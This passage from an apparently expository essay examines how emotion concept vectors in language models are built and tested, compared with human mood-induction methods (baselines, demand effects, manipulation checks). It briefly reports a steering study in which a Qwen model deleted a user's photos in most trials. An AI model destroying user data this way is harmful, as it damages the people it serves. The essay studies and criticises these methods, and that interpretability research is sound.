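In the Tylenol test, for example, only the dose changes. With averaged word vectors, replacing 1,000 with 8,000 in a prompt of $n$ words would change the score by

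$$\frac{(x_{8000} - x_{1000})\cdot d}{n},$$

which doesn't depend on any of the other words. The "afraid" score would change by exactly as much if the user had walked 8,000 metres instead of 1,000. To recognise that one number is dangerous and the other isn't, a model has to combine the number with the drug and the unit.

Claude's activations showed signs of this combination. In the version where the user feels great, the early layers showed no clear difference between the doses at the digit that changed. The gap in the "terrified" score appeared only in later layers and was largest just before the assistant's reply.

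Averaging word scores also handles negation poorly. Suppose "afraid" scores 3 and every other word scores 0. "I am feeling afraid now" then averages 3/5, or 0.6, and adding "not" lowers the average only to 3/6, or 0.5. In Claude's early layers, the vectors behaved somewhat like this, with similar scores at the emotion word whether or not the user denied the feeling. By the late layers, the score for the denied emotion had dropped to near zero.

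In a third test, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical sentences. An average over the words in those shared sentences would be the same in both cases. The "happy" score in Claude's early layers also differed little on those sentences, but in the late layers it was higher after the good opening. This difference was small for much of the shared text and became pronounced just before the reply.

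Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 prompts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers back to each. In the late layers, a reference to one person raised the score for that person's emotion but not the other's. Averaging the words can't produce this result, because "Ann is calm but Ben is angry" and "Ann is angry but Ben is calm" contain the same words and so have the same average.

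These results are good evidence that the vectors respond to context, at least in later layers. But the layer-by-layer results for the Tylenol and marriage prompts each come from a single pair of prompts. The results also don't rule out more complex associations: a language model could have learned that "8000 mg of Tylenol" goes with "overdose", just as static vectors reflect that "urn" goes with "grief". Barenholtz accepts that his comparisons can't fully separate these richer associations from something different in nature.

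The probes in *Whether, Not Which* reached perfect separation in the first 9% to 38% of the layers. The study compares this to the brain's rapid detection of emotional significance, before a person identifies the emotion. But in Claude, early layers mostly reflected the literal words. If the same is true of Llama and Gemma, the probes' early success may come largely from words like "urn" and "died", which would make it the part of the study most open to Barenholtz's objection.

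Another of the study's experiments is harder to explain by vocabulary alone. In the smallest chat model, disabling a single attention layer (a part that combines information across tokens) lowered accuracy at naming the vignettes' emotions by more than 20% for at least 12 of the 16 layers. Only one layer had such an effect for texts with emotion words. This model apparently relied much more on combining information when the emotion word was missing. In the larger models, at most one attention layer had such an effect for either set of texts, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

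### What each control can rule out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing emotion words | The probe needs the name of the emotion | It responds to other words that go with the emotion |
| Comparison with averaged word vectors | Fixed word associations account for all of the probe's accuracy | The model has learned richer associations between phrases |
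| Changing only a quantity | The probe scores each word separately | The model associates a particular phrase with danger |
| Negation | The probe responds to an emotion word wherever it appears | The probe relies on vocabulary in texts that don't name the emotion |
| Identical sentences after different openings | The probe responds only to the current words | The model carries forward a word from the opening |
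| Two people with different emotions | The probe ignores who has which emotion | The model only links a name to an emotion word |

The comparison with averaged word vectors tests the stimuli, while the last four controls test a finished probe. Stories can therefore fail the first test and still produce a vector that passes the others. Claude's stories may well do this. Averaged word vectors could probably sort many of them by emotion, yet the "afraid" vector built from them responded to a dangerous dose of Tylenol.

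## What the comparison condition removes and what it leaves

The effect of a mood induction is always a difference, either from another group or from an earlier rating. A concept vector is also a difference, between texts that convey the concept and other texts. Changing the comparison can change either result, even if the emotional stimuli stay the same.

### Neutral conditions in people

An ideal neutral film would leave people's mood unchanged. Such films are hard to find, and most people don't start out in a neutral mood. Before their inductions, participants in the online study by Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues rated their joviality at 1.52 on average, between "a little" and "moderately", and their sadness at only 0.80. The researchers admitted only people who passed a short screening for depression, which probably made the sample more cheerful.

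The neutral groups were told to get into a neutral mood before they watched the documentary about magnets. Documentaries can be boring, so the researchers had picked one with fast editing. Joviality still fell slightly:

| Condition | Change in joviality | Change in sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | +0.62 | −0.40 |
| Neutral | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| Sad | −0.94 | +0.90 |

Boredom could explain this fall, since the joviality scale includes words like "lively" and "energetic". The fall was statistically significant only when the analysis did not adjust for participants' tendency to present themselves favourably.

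If the researchers had used only the happy and sad groups and taken no ratings beforehand, they would have found a large gap in joviality without knowing which group had changed. The earlier ratings show that both did, and that the sad group changed more. Compared with the neutral group, however, the happy group changed more, ending 0.87 higher while the sad group ended 0.69 lower. Which comparison is better depends on why the neutral group became less jovial. If eight minutes of any online study would have had this effect, the neutral group is the right baseline. If the magnets caused the drop, using that baseline exaggerates the effect of the happy induction. Adding a group that simply waited for eight minutes would help to show which explanation is right.

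Neutral statements have a similar problem. In a separate study, 106 people rated how Velten statements made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Positive statements averaged 6.84 and negative ones 3.15, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5. But neutral facts averaged 5.74, so the negative statements appear more than twice as strong as the positive ones when both are compared with neutral facts. Mildly pleasant neutral materials could therefore partly explain why Joseph and colleagues found a larger effect for negative inductions.

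Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues also wrote neutral statements about the reader, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else", to remove the self-reference confound in Velten's materials. Mood changed about equally with either kind of neutral statement. Self-reference therefore seems to matter little for mood ratings, though it could still affect other outcomes, such as memory.

### Three baselines for the same emotion

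The sentence "This film is wonderful" can be compared with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours" (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*). The comparison with "awful" gives a direction from bad to good but removes what the two sentences share, which is that both express an opinion. To steer a model towards a subject such as politics in general, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) therefore averages over both sides and subtracts the average for neutral sentences.

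Neutral text also may not lie halfway between opposite emotions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes positive and negative emotions as two arms that spread out from a neutral point. If the arms don't point in opposite directions, "happy minus neutral" is not the reverse of "sad minus neutral".

Researchers who want a fear vector have at least three options for the baseline:

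- **Other emotions.** Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all 171 emotions, which gives the same direction as subtracting the average over the other 170.
- **Unrelated neutral text**, such as dialogues about programming.
- **Matched neutral text**, which keeps the characters and setting but removes the emotional event.

Suppose that each activation has three numbers. The first responds only to fear, the second to unpleasantness, and the third to storytelling.

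| Texts | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Stories about fear | (3, 4, 5) |
| Stories about sadness | (0, 4, 5) |
| Stories about anger | (0, 5, 5) |
| Stories about joy | (0, −3, 5) |
| Neutral dialogues | (0, 0, 1) |
| Matched neutral stories | (0, 0, 5) |

The stories about fear then give three different fear vectors:

| Baseline | Average subtracted | Fear vector |
|---|---|---|
| The other three emotions | (0, 2, 5) | (3, 2, 0) |
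| Neutral dialogues | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 4, 4) |
| Matched neutral stories | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4, 0) |

With neutral dialogues as the baseline, a probe would give any story a higher fear score, even a dull one. Using matched stories as the baseline removes this confound but leaves all the unpleasantness in the fear vector, so a sad story would also score fairly high. Using the other emotions removes half of the unpleasantness, but the amount depends on which emotions are included. Without joy, the average to subtract would be (0, 4.5, 5) and the fear vector would be (3, −0.5, 0), so unpleasantness would slightly lower the fear score.

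The best baseline depends on what the probe is meant to distinguish. Stories about other emotions suit a probe for distinguishing fear from anger, and matched neutral stories suit one for distinguishing frightening events from uneventful ones. But matched stories can still differ in more than the target emotion. In the vignette about the college fund, only the emotional version includes a theft, and the neutral version is mildly good news.

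Changing the reference point can greatly change the result even when the texts stay the same. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found the 20 main directions in which the activations for positive reviews spread out from a reference point, then measured how much of the difference between positive and negative reviews in a new domain lay within those directions. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 52% when the reference point was the positive reviews' own average and 78% when it was a centre shared with the negative reviews. For tweets for or against a political position, the same change made almost no difference.

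*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that, for mathematical concepts, a different choice of texts, token position and reference captured more of the subject's structure. It proposed testing every combination of these choices on several kinds of concept.

### The pain axis and its baseline

Tagliabue and colleagues wanted to know whether models represent pain separately from fear and from negative feeling in general, so their choice of baseline was central. They subtracted the average activation for five kinds of control sentence from the average for five kinds of painful situation. The controls described fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states of the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts.

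In the first version of the paper, which appeared in September 2026, the researchers argued that the direction was specific to pain because it had low cosine similarities with the vectors for fear (+0.12) and negative emotion (+0.21). But the controls included sentences about fear and negative emotion, so the subtraction had already removed much of what pain shares with them. In the second version, later that month, the researchers also built all the vectors against a common neutral baseline, and the similarities rose to +0.58 and +0.77.

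Simple algebra shows how large this effect can be. Let $a$ be the unpleasantness that pain shares with the three negative controls, and let $p$, $f$, $n$ and $w$ be what is specific to pain, fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world. Suppose all five have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Relative to neutral text, pain is $a + p$ and fear is $a + f$, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. If bodily sensations count as neutral, subtracting the average of the five controls gives

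$$v_{\text{pain}} = (a+p) - \tfrac{1}{5}\big[(a+f)+(a+n)+(a+w)\big] = 0.4a + p - 0.2(f+n+w).$$

The similarity between this vector and $a + f$ is

$$\frac{0.4-0.2}{\sqrt{1.28}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.125.$$

Pain and fear still have half of their squared length in common relative to neutral text, but now look almost unrelated.

Barenholtz repeated the comparison with averaged static word embeddings of the same sentences and found the same pattern. The table also includes a third construction from the second version of the pain study, where the baseline for every vector is the average of the controls.

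| Baseline | Fear, algebra | Fear, language models | Fear, word embeddings | Negative emotion, language models | Negative emotion, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Neutral for all vectors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Controls for all vectors | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

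The close match between the algebra and the language models is partly luck, since real emotions are not arranged as neatly as the algebra assumes. But this construction would produce roughly the same low similarities even if pain and fear had a lot in common. Word embeddings also give similar numbers, so neither the large overlap nor the small remainder shows that a model represents pain more deeply than through vocabulary.

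The original baseline may also explain why models steered *away* from pain produced an odd mix of calm and alarmed statements. Subtracting the pain vector amounts to adding the average of the controls, some of which were calm and some frightening.

#### What survived

Even with the neutral baseline, the pain vector differs from the fear and negative-emotion vectors. The average similarities imply that those two vectors together leave roughly 40% of the pain vector's squared length unexplained. The original vector also still separates pain from the controls. On held-out sentences from the more natural of the two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in the language models, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for word embeddings. Subtracting the controls is a reasonable choice when the goal is to tell pain apart from them.

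Part of what remains is a response to injury. Tagliabue and colleagues tested sentences about injuries in which the person feels no pain. In every model, these scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls.

The difference between harm to the model and a user's suffering also remained. Conversations in which someone mistreats the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis than those in which a user is suffering. Word embeddings did not reproduce this difference, giving gaps that ranged from −0.44 to +0.30.

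But this gap depends on the comparison too, because insults and grief differ in much more than who is harmed. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote 60 conversations so that users directed the same remarks at themselves, for example changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This lowered the score by 0.45 standard deviations on average, less than half of the original gap. The rest may come from the content of the conversations. The smaller difference is better evidence that the target of the harm matters, although the scores for fear and negative emotion also fell slightly.

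The target may just be whoever speaks next. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant said the hurtful things and the user was about to reply, the gap was still 0.98.

The results of the steering experiments depend on the alternative the model is offered, though not on cosine similarities. When a Qwen model could either delete the user's photos or do nothing, it deleted them in 75% of trials when steered with the pain vector and in 59% when steered with a sadness vector. When the alternative was to turn on a lamp, the figures were 83% for pain and 10% for sadness. An experiment that offered doing nothing as the only alternative would have made pain and sadness look much more alike.

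### Removing the main variation in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues use neutral text in another way. The last step of their method removes from each emotion vector the main directions in which neutral dialogues vary. This can make a probe less noisy, but it can only remove features that vary within the neutral set. In the example, the fear vector built against neutral dialogues was (3, 4, 4). None of those dialogues tells a story, so the third number hardly varies among them and the confound stays in the vector. But if some of the dialogues are about crashed programs and others about holiday recipes, the second number, which measures unpleasantness, may vary a lot. Removing it would leave (3, 0, 4).

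The pain study carried a greater risk of removing part of the concept, because the researchers removed the main directions of variation across all the control sentences, not just the neutral ones. Those controls ranged from neutral facts to frightening situations, so unpleasantness was probably one of the main ways they differed. Removing it would have made pain look even less like fear. When the researchers switched to the common neutral baseline, they also took these directions from neutral sentences, so the rise from +0.12 to +0.58 reflects both changes. Judging from the algebra, the change in the average alone could account for most of the rise.

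Adding uneventful stories by the same writer to the neutral set would let the method detect and remove habits that vary across all of that writer's fiction. But it would still miss a gesture that the writer gives only to frightened characters.

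## Demand effects in people and in models

A sad film and a documentary about magnets put people in different moods, but they also lead people to expect different questions. Someone who watches a lion cub find his father dead and is then asked to rate adjectives such as "downhearted" can guess which answer the researcher wants. If that guess changes the rating, the difference between the groups reflects expectations as well as mood.

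The psychiatrist Martin Orne called such cues demand characteristics. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush trace the idea from Orne's work on hypnosis to current disputes. In his 1962 account, Orne drew on the observation that people will carry out boring and even unpleasant tasks when an experimenter asks them to. He concluded that most participants want to be "good subjects" who help science, so they try to work out what the study is about and act accordingly.

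Participants can pick up cues about the expected result from campus rumours, the advertisement for the study, the experimenter's manner or the design itself. Most mood inductions give people the same test before and after the treatment, and Orne wrote that in studies with this design "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

Corneille and Lush describe cases where such cues seem to have produced a well-known result. In the 1960s, Berkowitz and LePage reported that the mere presence of a weapon made people more vengeful. Page and Scheidt generally failed to reproduce this effect, except in participants who knew the hypothesis. In 2012, Doyen and colleagues showed that reminders of old age made people walk slower or faster, depending on which the experimenter expected.

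### The dispute over the Velten procedure

The Velten procedure was clearly open to this criticism because it tells participants which mood to feel. Polivy and Doyle raised the issue in 1980, and Buchwald, Strack and Coyne took it up a year later. Part of the critics' evidence was that participants asked to act as though the statements had depressed them respond much like participants who went through the real procedure.

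Orne had used the same kind of test, which he called a quasi-control, to study hypnosis. He had some people pretend to be hypnotised, and experimenters could not tell them from people who had been hypnotised. But he said that a quasi-control cannot prove that demand caused a result. It shows only that the experiment has not ruled out demand.

According to Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues, defenders of the Velten procedure argued that people who can simulate a mood on request won't necessarily do so when nobody has asked. Clark adds that the procedure reproduces many effects of naturally depressed mood, including some that participants probably couldn't fake.

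Finegan and Seligman (1995), in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, tested whether the instruction to feel a mood was enough to produce the usual reports. They told placebo groups to feel either a positive or a negative mood, but gave them Velten's neutral statements to read. These groups did not differ from each other or from a group that received the ordinary neutral procedure. Only the real positive and negative statements produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility. They designed a second study to exclude two other explanations, and concluded that the mood effects are genuine.

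This is good evidence that the instruction is not enough to produce the effect, but the placebo controls for only some of the demand. Participants who read "I have too many bad things in my life" get a strong hint about what to report, whereas those who try to feel sad while reading "Utah is the Beehive State" get a confusing one. The emotional statements may therefore create additional demand that the placebo groups did not experience.

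Westermann and colleagues reviewed many kinds of mood induction and concluded that demand could explain part of their effect but not all of it. They based this on the finding that effects tended to be smaller when researchers controlled for demand or did not tell participants the purpose of the study, and on the smaller but real effects on behaviour.

In *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023), participants saw positive, negative or neutral images with matching music or sound. Half had to appraise each image actively, and the others just watched. Both groups saw the same material and could draw the same conclusions about its purpose, so ratings that came purely from response bias should have been the same in both. Active appraisal considerably reduced the difference in ratings between the positive and negative conditions. This suggests that the ratings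 partly reflect real feelings, although the appraisal task could also have distracted participants from guessing the purpose. Software that reads facial expressions found no effect of the induction, so the facial data could not show which explanation was right.

Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues tried to reduce demand in advance by telling every group that the mood might take a while to appear and that no procedure suits everyone. They also dropped statements such as "What's the point of trying?", which might have reduced participants' effort on later tasks. As a further check, they measured how strongly participants tended to present themselves favourably. This tendency correlated with higher joviality before the induction (r = 0.29) but did not predict how much the happy induction raised joviality.

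However, wanting to look good is different from wanting to help the experimenter. Corneille and Lush cite a 2008 study by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start. Those who scored higher on social desirability were less likely to behave in line with it. When the researchers later asked participants whether they knew the hypothesis, none admitted that they did.

### How large demand effects are

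Coles, Wyatt and Frank estimated the size of demand effects in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. They pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied what they told participants about the hypothesis. On average, this information moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, about a sixth of the average effect that Joseph and colleagues found for mood inductions.

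But the effect of demand varied widely. The prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new study is likely to fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89. So demand could produce a large effect by itself in some experiments and hide a real one in others. The average may also understate the total effect of demand, because participants in the comparison groups could often guess the hypothesis without being told.

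Other recent work found smaller effects or none. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), 2,254 people played a game about sharing money, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitude to a group. Their beliefs about the study changed when they were told the hypothesis, but their behaviour, judgements and attitudes did not. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise conclude that the potential impact of demand in economics experiments is limited.

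None of these outcomes was a mood rating. The closest test for emotion comes from research on facial feedback, the idea that posing a smile makes people happier. *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects of facial feedback on emotional experience* reports three experiments with 573 students in the United States and Kenya. The researchers told some students that the poses should influence their emotions, told others that the poses should not, and gave the rest no hypothesis. This information changed the size of the effect, but the poses still influenced reported emotion in students who had been told to expect no influence.

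### When demand produces a real experience

Researchers in the Velten dispute assumed that a participant's mood either changes or is faked. Corneille and Lush argue that demand can also change what people actually experience. They distinguish three ways a cooperative participant might respond. Participants might fake a response, for example by ticking "sad" while feeling nothing, or they might deliberately imagine a sad situation and feel sad as a result. They might also produce the experience without realising that they are doing so, which Corneille and Lush call *phenomenological control* and compare to responses to hypnotic suggestion.

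In a 1966 experiment, participants had to decide whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. The water never contained salt, but many reported tasting it. In later interviews, about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. Other participants have reported psychedelic effects after taking a placebo.

If people can produce a taste because a question suggests it, they can probably produce sadness when an experimenter asks for it. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues describe a study that compared Velten statements, music, both together, and an instruction alone to enter the mood. All four conditions changed participants' moods, with no significant differences between them. But with 15 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

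This result seems to conflict with Finegan and Seligman's, whose placebo groups also received an instruction without emotional material. Perhaps people with nothing to read can think of something sad, while people busy reading facts about Utah cannot. If so, the instruction works by prompting participants to supply their own stimulus, and the resulting sadness is real but the researcher doesn't know what caused it.

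### Forms of demand in a model

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, so cues about the expected answer can affect a language model's output even though it hasn't volunteered for an experiment and nothing suggests that it wants to help science. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the computer scientist Alba María Mármol Romero notes that language models tend to infer which response the evaluator wants. Small changes to the wording or to the order of the answer options can also change their responses completely.

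Demand can enter an experiment on a model in at least four ways. The most direct is an instruction to be in a state. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, GPT-4 exchanged messages with people after being told to mimic an anxious or a non-anxious state. The anxious version sent more negative messages (d = 1.58) and far fewer positive ones (d = −2.93). Without any frightening event, the instruction produced larger differences than most mood inductions do in people.

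A questionnaire can also give away the expected answer. After a story about a car crash, the item "I am tense" has an obvious response, and a model can produce it by predicting what would fit the story. Even without a questionnaire, the stimulus may reveal its purpose. For example, a breathing exercise addressed to a chatbot has few uses other than making its answers calmer.

A model may recognise that it is taking a test. Many published papers include standard psychological questionnaires and the scores of anxious and calm people, and a model may have learned from these during training. Rewording the items makes recognition less likely, but they are still recognisable as questions about how tense the model feels.

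When researchers compare activations, the subtraction largely removes any of these cues that are identical in every condition, but not those that differ.

### Inducing anxiety by prompt

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a standard questionnaire for current anxiety. It has 20 items, each scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. In people, scores up to 37 count as little or no anxiety and scores of 45 or more count as high anxiety.

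The researchers put a text of about 300 words before each item and sent each item as a separate prompt. Five first-person texts each described a traumatic experience, such as a car accident or an ambush. In another condition, one of five relaxation exercises followed the trauma text.

| Condition | Average anxiety score |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 30.8 |
| After a trauma text | 67.8 |
| After a trauma text and a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

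Anxiety scores after the trauma texts ranged from 61.6 for the accident to 77.2 for a military experience. The relaxation exercises reversed about 63% of the rise. For comparison, the researchers used a neutral text about two-chamber legislatures, which raised anxiety less than any trauma text did, and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual, which reduced it less than any relaxation exercise did.

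These comparisons show that 300 words of arbitrary text would not have the same effect, but they don't rule out demand effects. Corneille and Lush warn that when expectations differ between the treatment and control groups, the treatment is confounded with the expectations. Expectations could differ here because an account of an ambush suggests that the next answer should be anxious, and a text about legislatures does not.

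The first-person narration also makes GPT-4's scores hard to interpret, because the model could have answered for the narrator. It read a person's account of their trauma, told as "I", and then rated the statement "I am worried". Ben-Zion and colleagues asked it to respond according to its "current state", but a model continuing the narrator's role would give the same high scores. They use "state anxiety" only as a metaphor for the model's answers on the scale.

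The design also can't detect a lasting state, because the trauma text came before every item and GPT-4 could draw each answer directly from it. The equivalent in a human study would be to show the film again before every question.

GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the texts, which two of the researchers then edited. The most effective relaxation exercise, which GPT-4 had written specifically for chatbots, lowered the average score to 35.6, within the range for little or no anxiety. An exercise about a winter scene lowered it only to 54. The chatbot exercise may have suited GPT-4 because GPT-4 wrote it, or it may have made the desired answer clearest. The study used only one exercise of each kind, so its results can't distinguish these explanations from the effects of ordinary differences in wording.

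#### Seven states in six models

In June 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues published a broader study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used standardised prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. They measured the results with rating scales and then tried to reduce each state with mindfulness techniques such as a breathing exercise.

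According to expert reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, the researchers ran each condition five times and included a neutral condition, which calmed the models far less than the mindfulness exercise. The neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that sadness, anger and disgust remained above their starting levels after the exercise. He considers five runs too few to support some of the more striking percentages.

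He also objects that the researchers used GPT-4 to draft the prompts they later tested it on. A model may respond strongly to a text that matches its own concept of anxiety. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the study also found the effects in models from other families, and experiments that pair different writer and reader models have found little special effect of a model reading its own text. The more serious problem is probably that a chatbot asked to write something anxiety-inducing will tend to make the purpose obvious, and any model can detect that.

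One result is harder to attribute to the rating scales. After the sadness induction, a model that had not been asked how it felt completed unfinished sentences more negatively, as people with depression do. However, the model may have just been continuing in the tone of the sad text, and Aceituno Cea notes that the researchers measured this effect in only one model.

### Persona vectors and the instruction behind them

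Demand affects what the model writes in these studies. It can also affect a concept vector if researchers use instructions to produce the contrast between conditions. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers build them.

The researchers begin with the name and a short description of a trait. A leading language model then writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair is an instruction to show the trait, and the other is an instruction to suppress it. The model under study answers under both prompts. The researchers average its activations over each answer, then subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the eliciting prompts.

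The eliciting and suppressing instructions are still in the model's context while it writes. Each average may therefore contain a part $t$ that reflects the answer's content and a part $m$ that reflects the instruction:

$$v = (t_{\text{show}} - t_{\text{suppress}}) + (m_{\text{show}} - m_{\text{suppress}}).$$

Using a system prompt on both sides of the contrast removes whatever is common to following instructions, but not the difference between being told to flatter and being told not to. A probe built from this vector could therefore partly detect which instruction the model received.

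The projection onto a persona vector at the last token of a prompt indicates how strongly the model will show the trait in its reply. This is useful for monitoring, but when the prompt asks for the trait, a vector that only detects the instruction could make the same prediction. Steering doesn't rule out this explanation either. Adding an "evil" vector makes a model suggest manipulation and harm, but adding a representation of "I have been told to be evil" might do the same.

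Data screening is more informative. Researchers can use persona vectors to find training examples likely to shift a model's personality, including some that filters based on language models miss. If those examples contain no instruction to show the trait, the vector must be responding to something else in the text. Researchers could test this more directly by feeding the finished answers back to the model without the system prompts, as Xing and colleagues did with their stories, and rebuilding the vector.

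An uninstructed control would not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues built vectors for more than 275 characters, such as a teacher or a trickster, by telling models to play them. The vectors differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the model's default assistant. Comparing a model told to be anxious with one given no instruction might therefore find a direction for playing a role, which would respond to a cheerful character as well as an anxious one.

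### Crossing content with instruction

Researchers can apply the placebo design of Finegan and Seligman to models, and can complete it more easily than with people. They would pair frightening or neutral text with either an instruction to feel afraid or no instruction, run all four combinations from the same starting point, and compare the scores on a fear probe. The table gives four possible results, with the score for neutral text and no instruction set to zero.

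| What affects the score | Neutral text, instruction | Frightening text, no instruction | Frightening text, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The instruction only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both, independently | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the combination | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A study that compared only neutral text without an instruction and frightening text with one would find a difference of 3 every time.

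If only the frightening text matters, the instruction is harmless and researchers can leave it out. If only the instruction matters, the probe's name should reflect that, for example "told to be afraid". If each has an independent effect, the usual comparison exaggerates the effect of the text, here by half. If the effect appears only when both are present, the model may need the instruction in order to apply the text to itself, much as people may need encouragement to imagine themselves in a film.

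Finegan and Seligman's result rules out the possibility that only the instruction matters. It doesn't show whether the statements would work without the instruction, since the real Velten procedure includes one. Films work without an instruction and work better with one, so both the film and the instruction seem to contribute.

In one study, an instruction to mimic anxiety changed GPT-4's messages. In another, trauma texts changed its questionnaire scores without an instruction to be anxious. The studies used different measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

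#### Comparing directions as well as scores

With activations, researchers can also check whether the text and the instruction move the model in the same direction. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, and that neutral text without an instruction gives (0, 0). Frightening text alone gives (3, 0), the instruction alone gives (1, 3), and the two together give (4, 3). The usual comparison would produce the vector (4, 3), which has length 5. On this vector, frightening text alone scores

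$$\frac{3\times4 + 0\times3}{5} = 2.4,$$

and the instruction with neutral text scores

$$\frac{1\times4 + 3\times3}{5} = 2.6.$$

The probe would thus give a slightly higher fear score to a vacuum cleaner manual with an instruction to be afraid than to a frightening story without one. A vector built from the uninstructed texts would be (3, 0) and give the story 3 and the manual 1. If the text and the instruction had moved the activations in the same direction, the choice of comparison would matter much less.

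#### Additional conditions

An instruction such as "feel afraid" contains an emotion word, so it could raise the score through vocabulary alone. Researchers could add a condition that mentions fear without asking for it, for example by saying that the text comes from a study of fear. They could also borrow the counter-instruction from the facial feedback experiments and tell the model that they expect the text to have no effect. If the score still rises, simple compliance is unlikely to be the cause, although the model might have failed to follow the instruction for other reasons.

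Even the complete design, like the Velten placebo, does not remove the demand created by the text itself. Researchers could reduce it by giving the model another reason to read the text, such as correcting the spelling in a witness statement, and then using a measure that doesn't involve questions about emotion.

Researchers could measure how much demand remains with a quasi-control, in which they describe the experiment to a fresh copy of the model, without the emotional text, and ask it to predict the scores. If it predicted a rise from about 31 to 68, knowledge of how frightened people answer would be enough to explain GPT-4's questionnaire scores. But as Orne cautioned for people, an accurate prediction wouldn't prove that the original answers came from that knowledge.

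### Whether compliance and state can be separated

A deeper objection to applying this debate to models is that it makes no sense to ask whether a model's state is real or merely compliant. A person who complies with an instruction to act sad may be in a quite different mood underneath. A language model, however, computes everything from its context and its fixed weights, and an instruction and a sad story are both parts of the context. On this view, whatever the context makes the model compute is its state.

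This is right for some purposes. A company that uses a chatbot for mental health support needs to know whether distressing conversations make the chatbot's replies worse, even if the cause is compliance. It also fits the point that imagined sadness in people is still sadness. Of the three strategies that Corneille and Lush describe, faking has the clearest possible counterpart in a model. The model's answers would express anxiety while its activations looked the same as in a calm conversation. Phenomenological control has no counterpart unless one assumes that the model has experiences.

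But the objection doesn't make the crossed design pointless, because different parts of the context can have different effects. In the numerical example, the instruction and the frightening text both change the model's state, but in different ways, so it would be wrong to give them the same label. Their effects may also differ in breadth. An instruction to sound anxious might change only the tone of the replies, while a frightening text might also change which risks the model takes. Ho and colleagues found that models could describe and rate an emotional scene as intended and still gamble, on average, much as before. If researchers found that instructions and emotional texts produced the same directions, affected the same tasks and were equally easy to override with a counter-instruction, the distinction between compliance and state would describe little.

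## Manipulation checks for models

To compare the effects of a text and an instruction, researchers need a manipulation check for the state that both should change. Psychologists need such checks because, as *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* points out, experimenters can't assign people to a state such as fear, only to a procedure that should produce it. If participants find a frightening film silly and nobody checks, the experimenter may conclude that fear has no effect on memory even though no one was afraid.

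### How often psychologists check

In a 2021 review, Chester and Lasko examined 348 manipulations from 49 social psychology articles. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that about 42% came with no evidence of validity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, about 40% relied on face validity alone, meaning that the procedure looked right. Only 9% had both a supporting citation and a test, such as a pilot study or a manipulation check. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* gives a figure of 48% for face validity alone and reports that only a third of the manipulations had a manipulation check, often a single question.

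Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, also found manipulation checks in a third of 614 articles from five psychology journals. In 88% of the articles with a check, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point in the procedure.

Many checks also test very little. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, coded a year of articles from a leading social psychology journal. Half of the 143 experiments had a check, but some of these only asked whether participants remembered their instructions, and others made the desired answer obvious. In about 5% of all the studies, the researchers tried to show that the manipulation had changed the intended state without changing something else.

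### What a passed check shows

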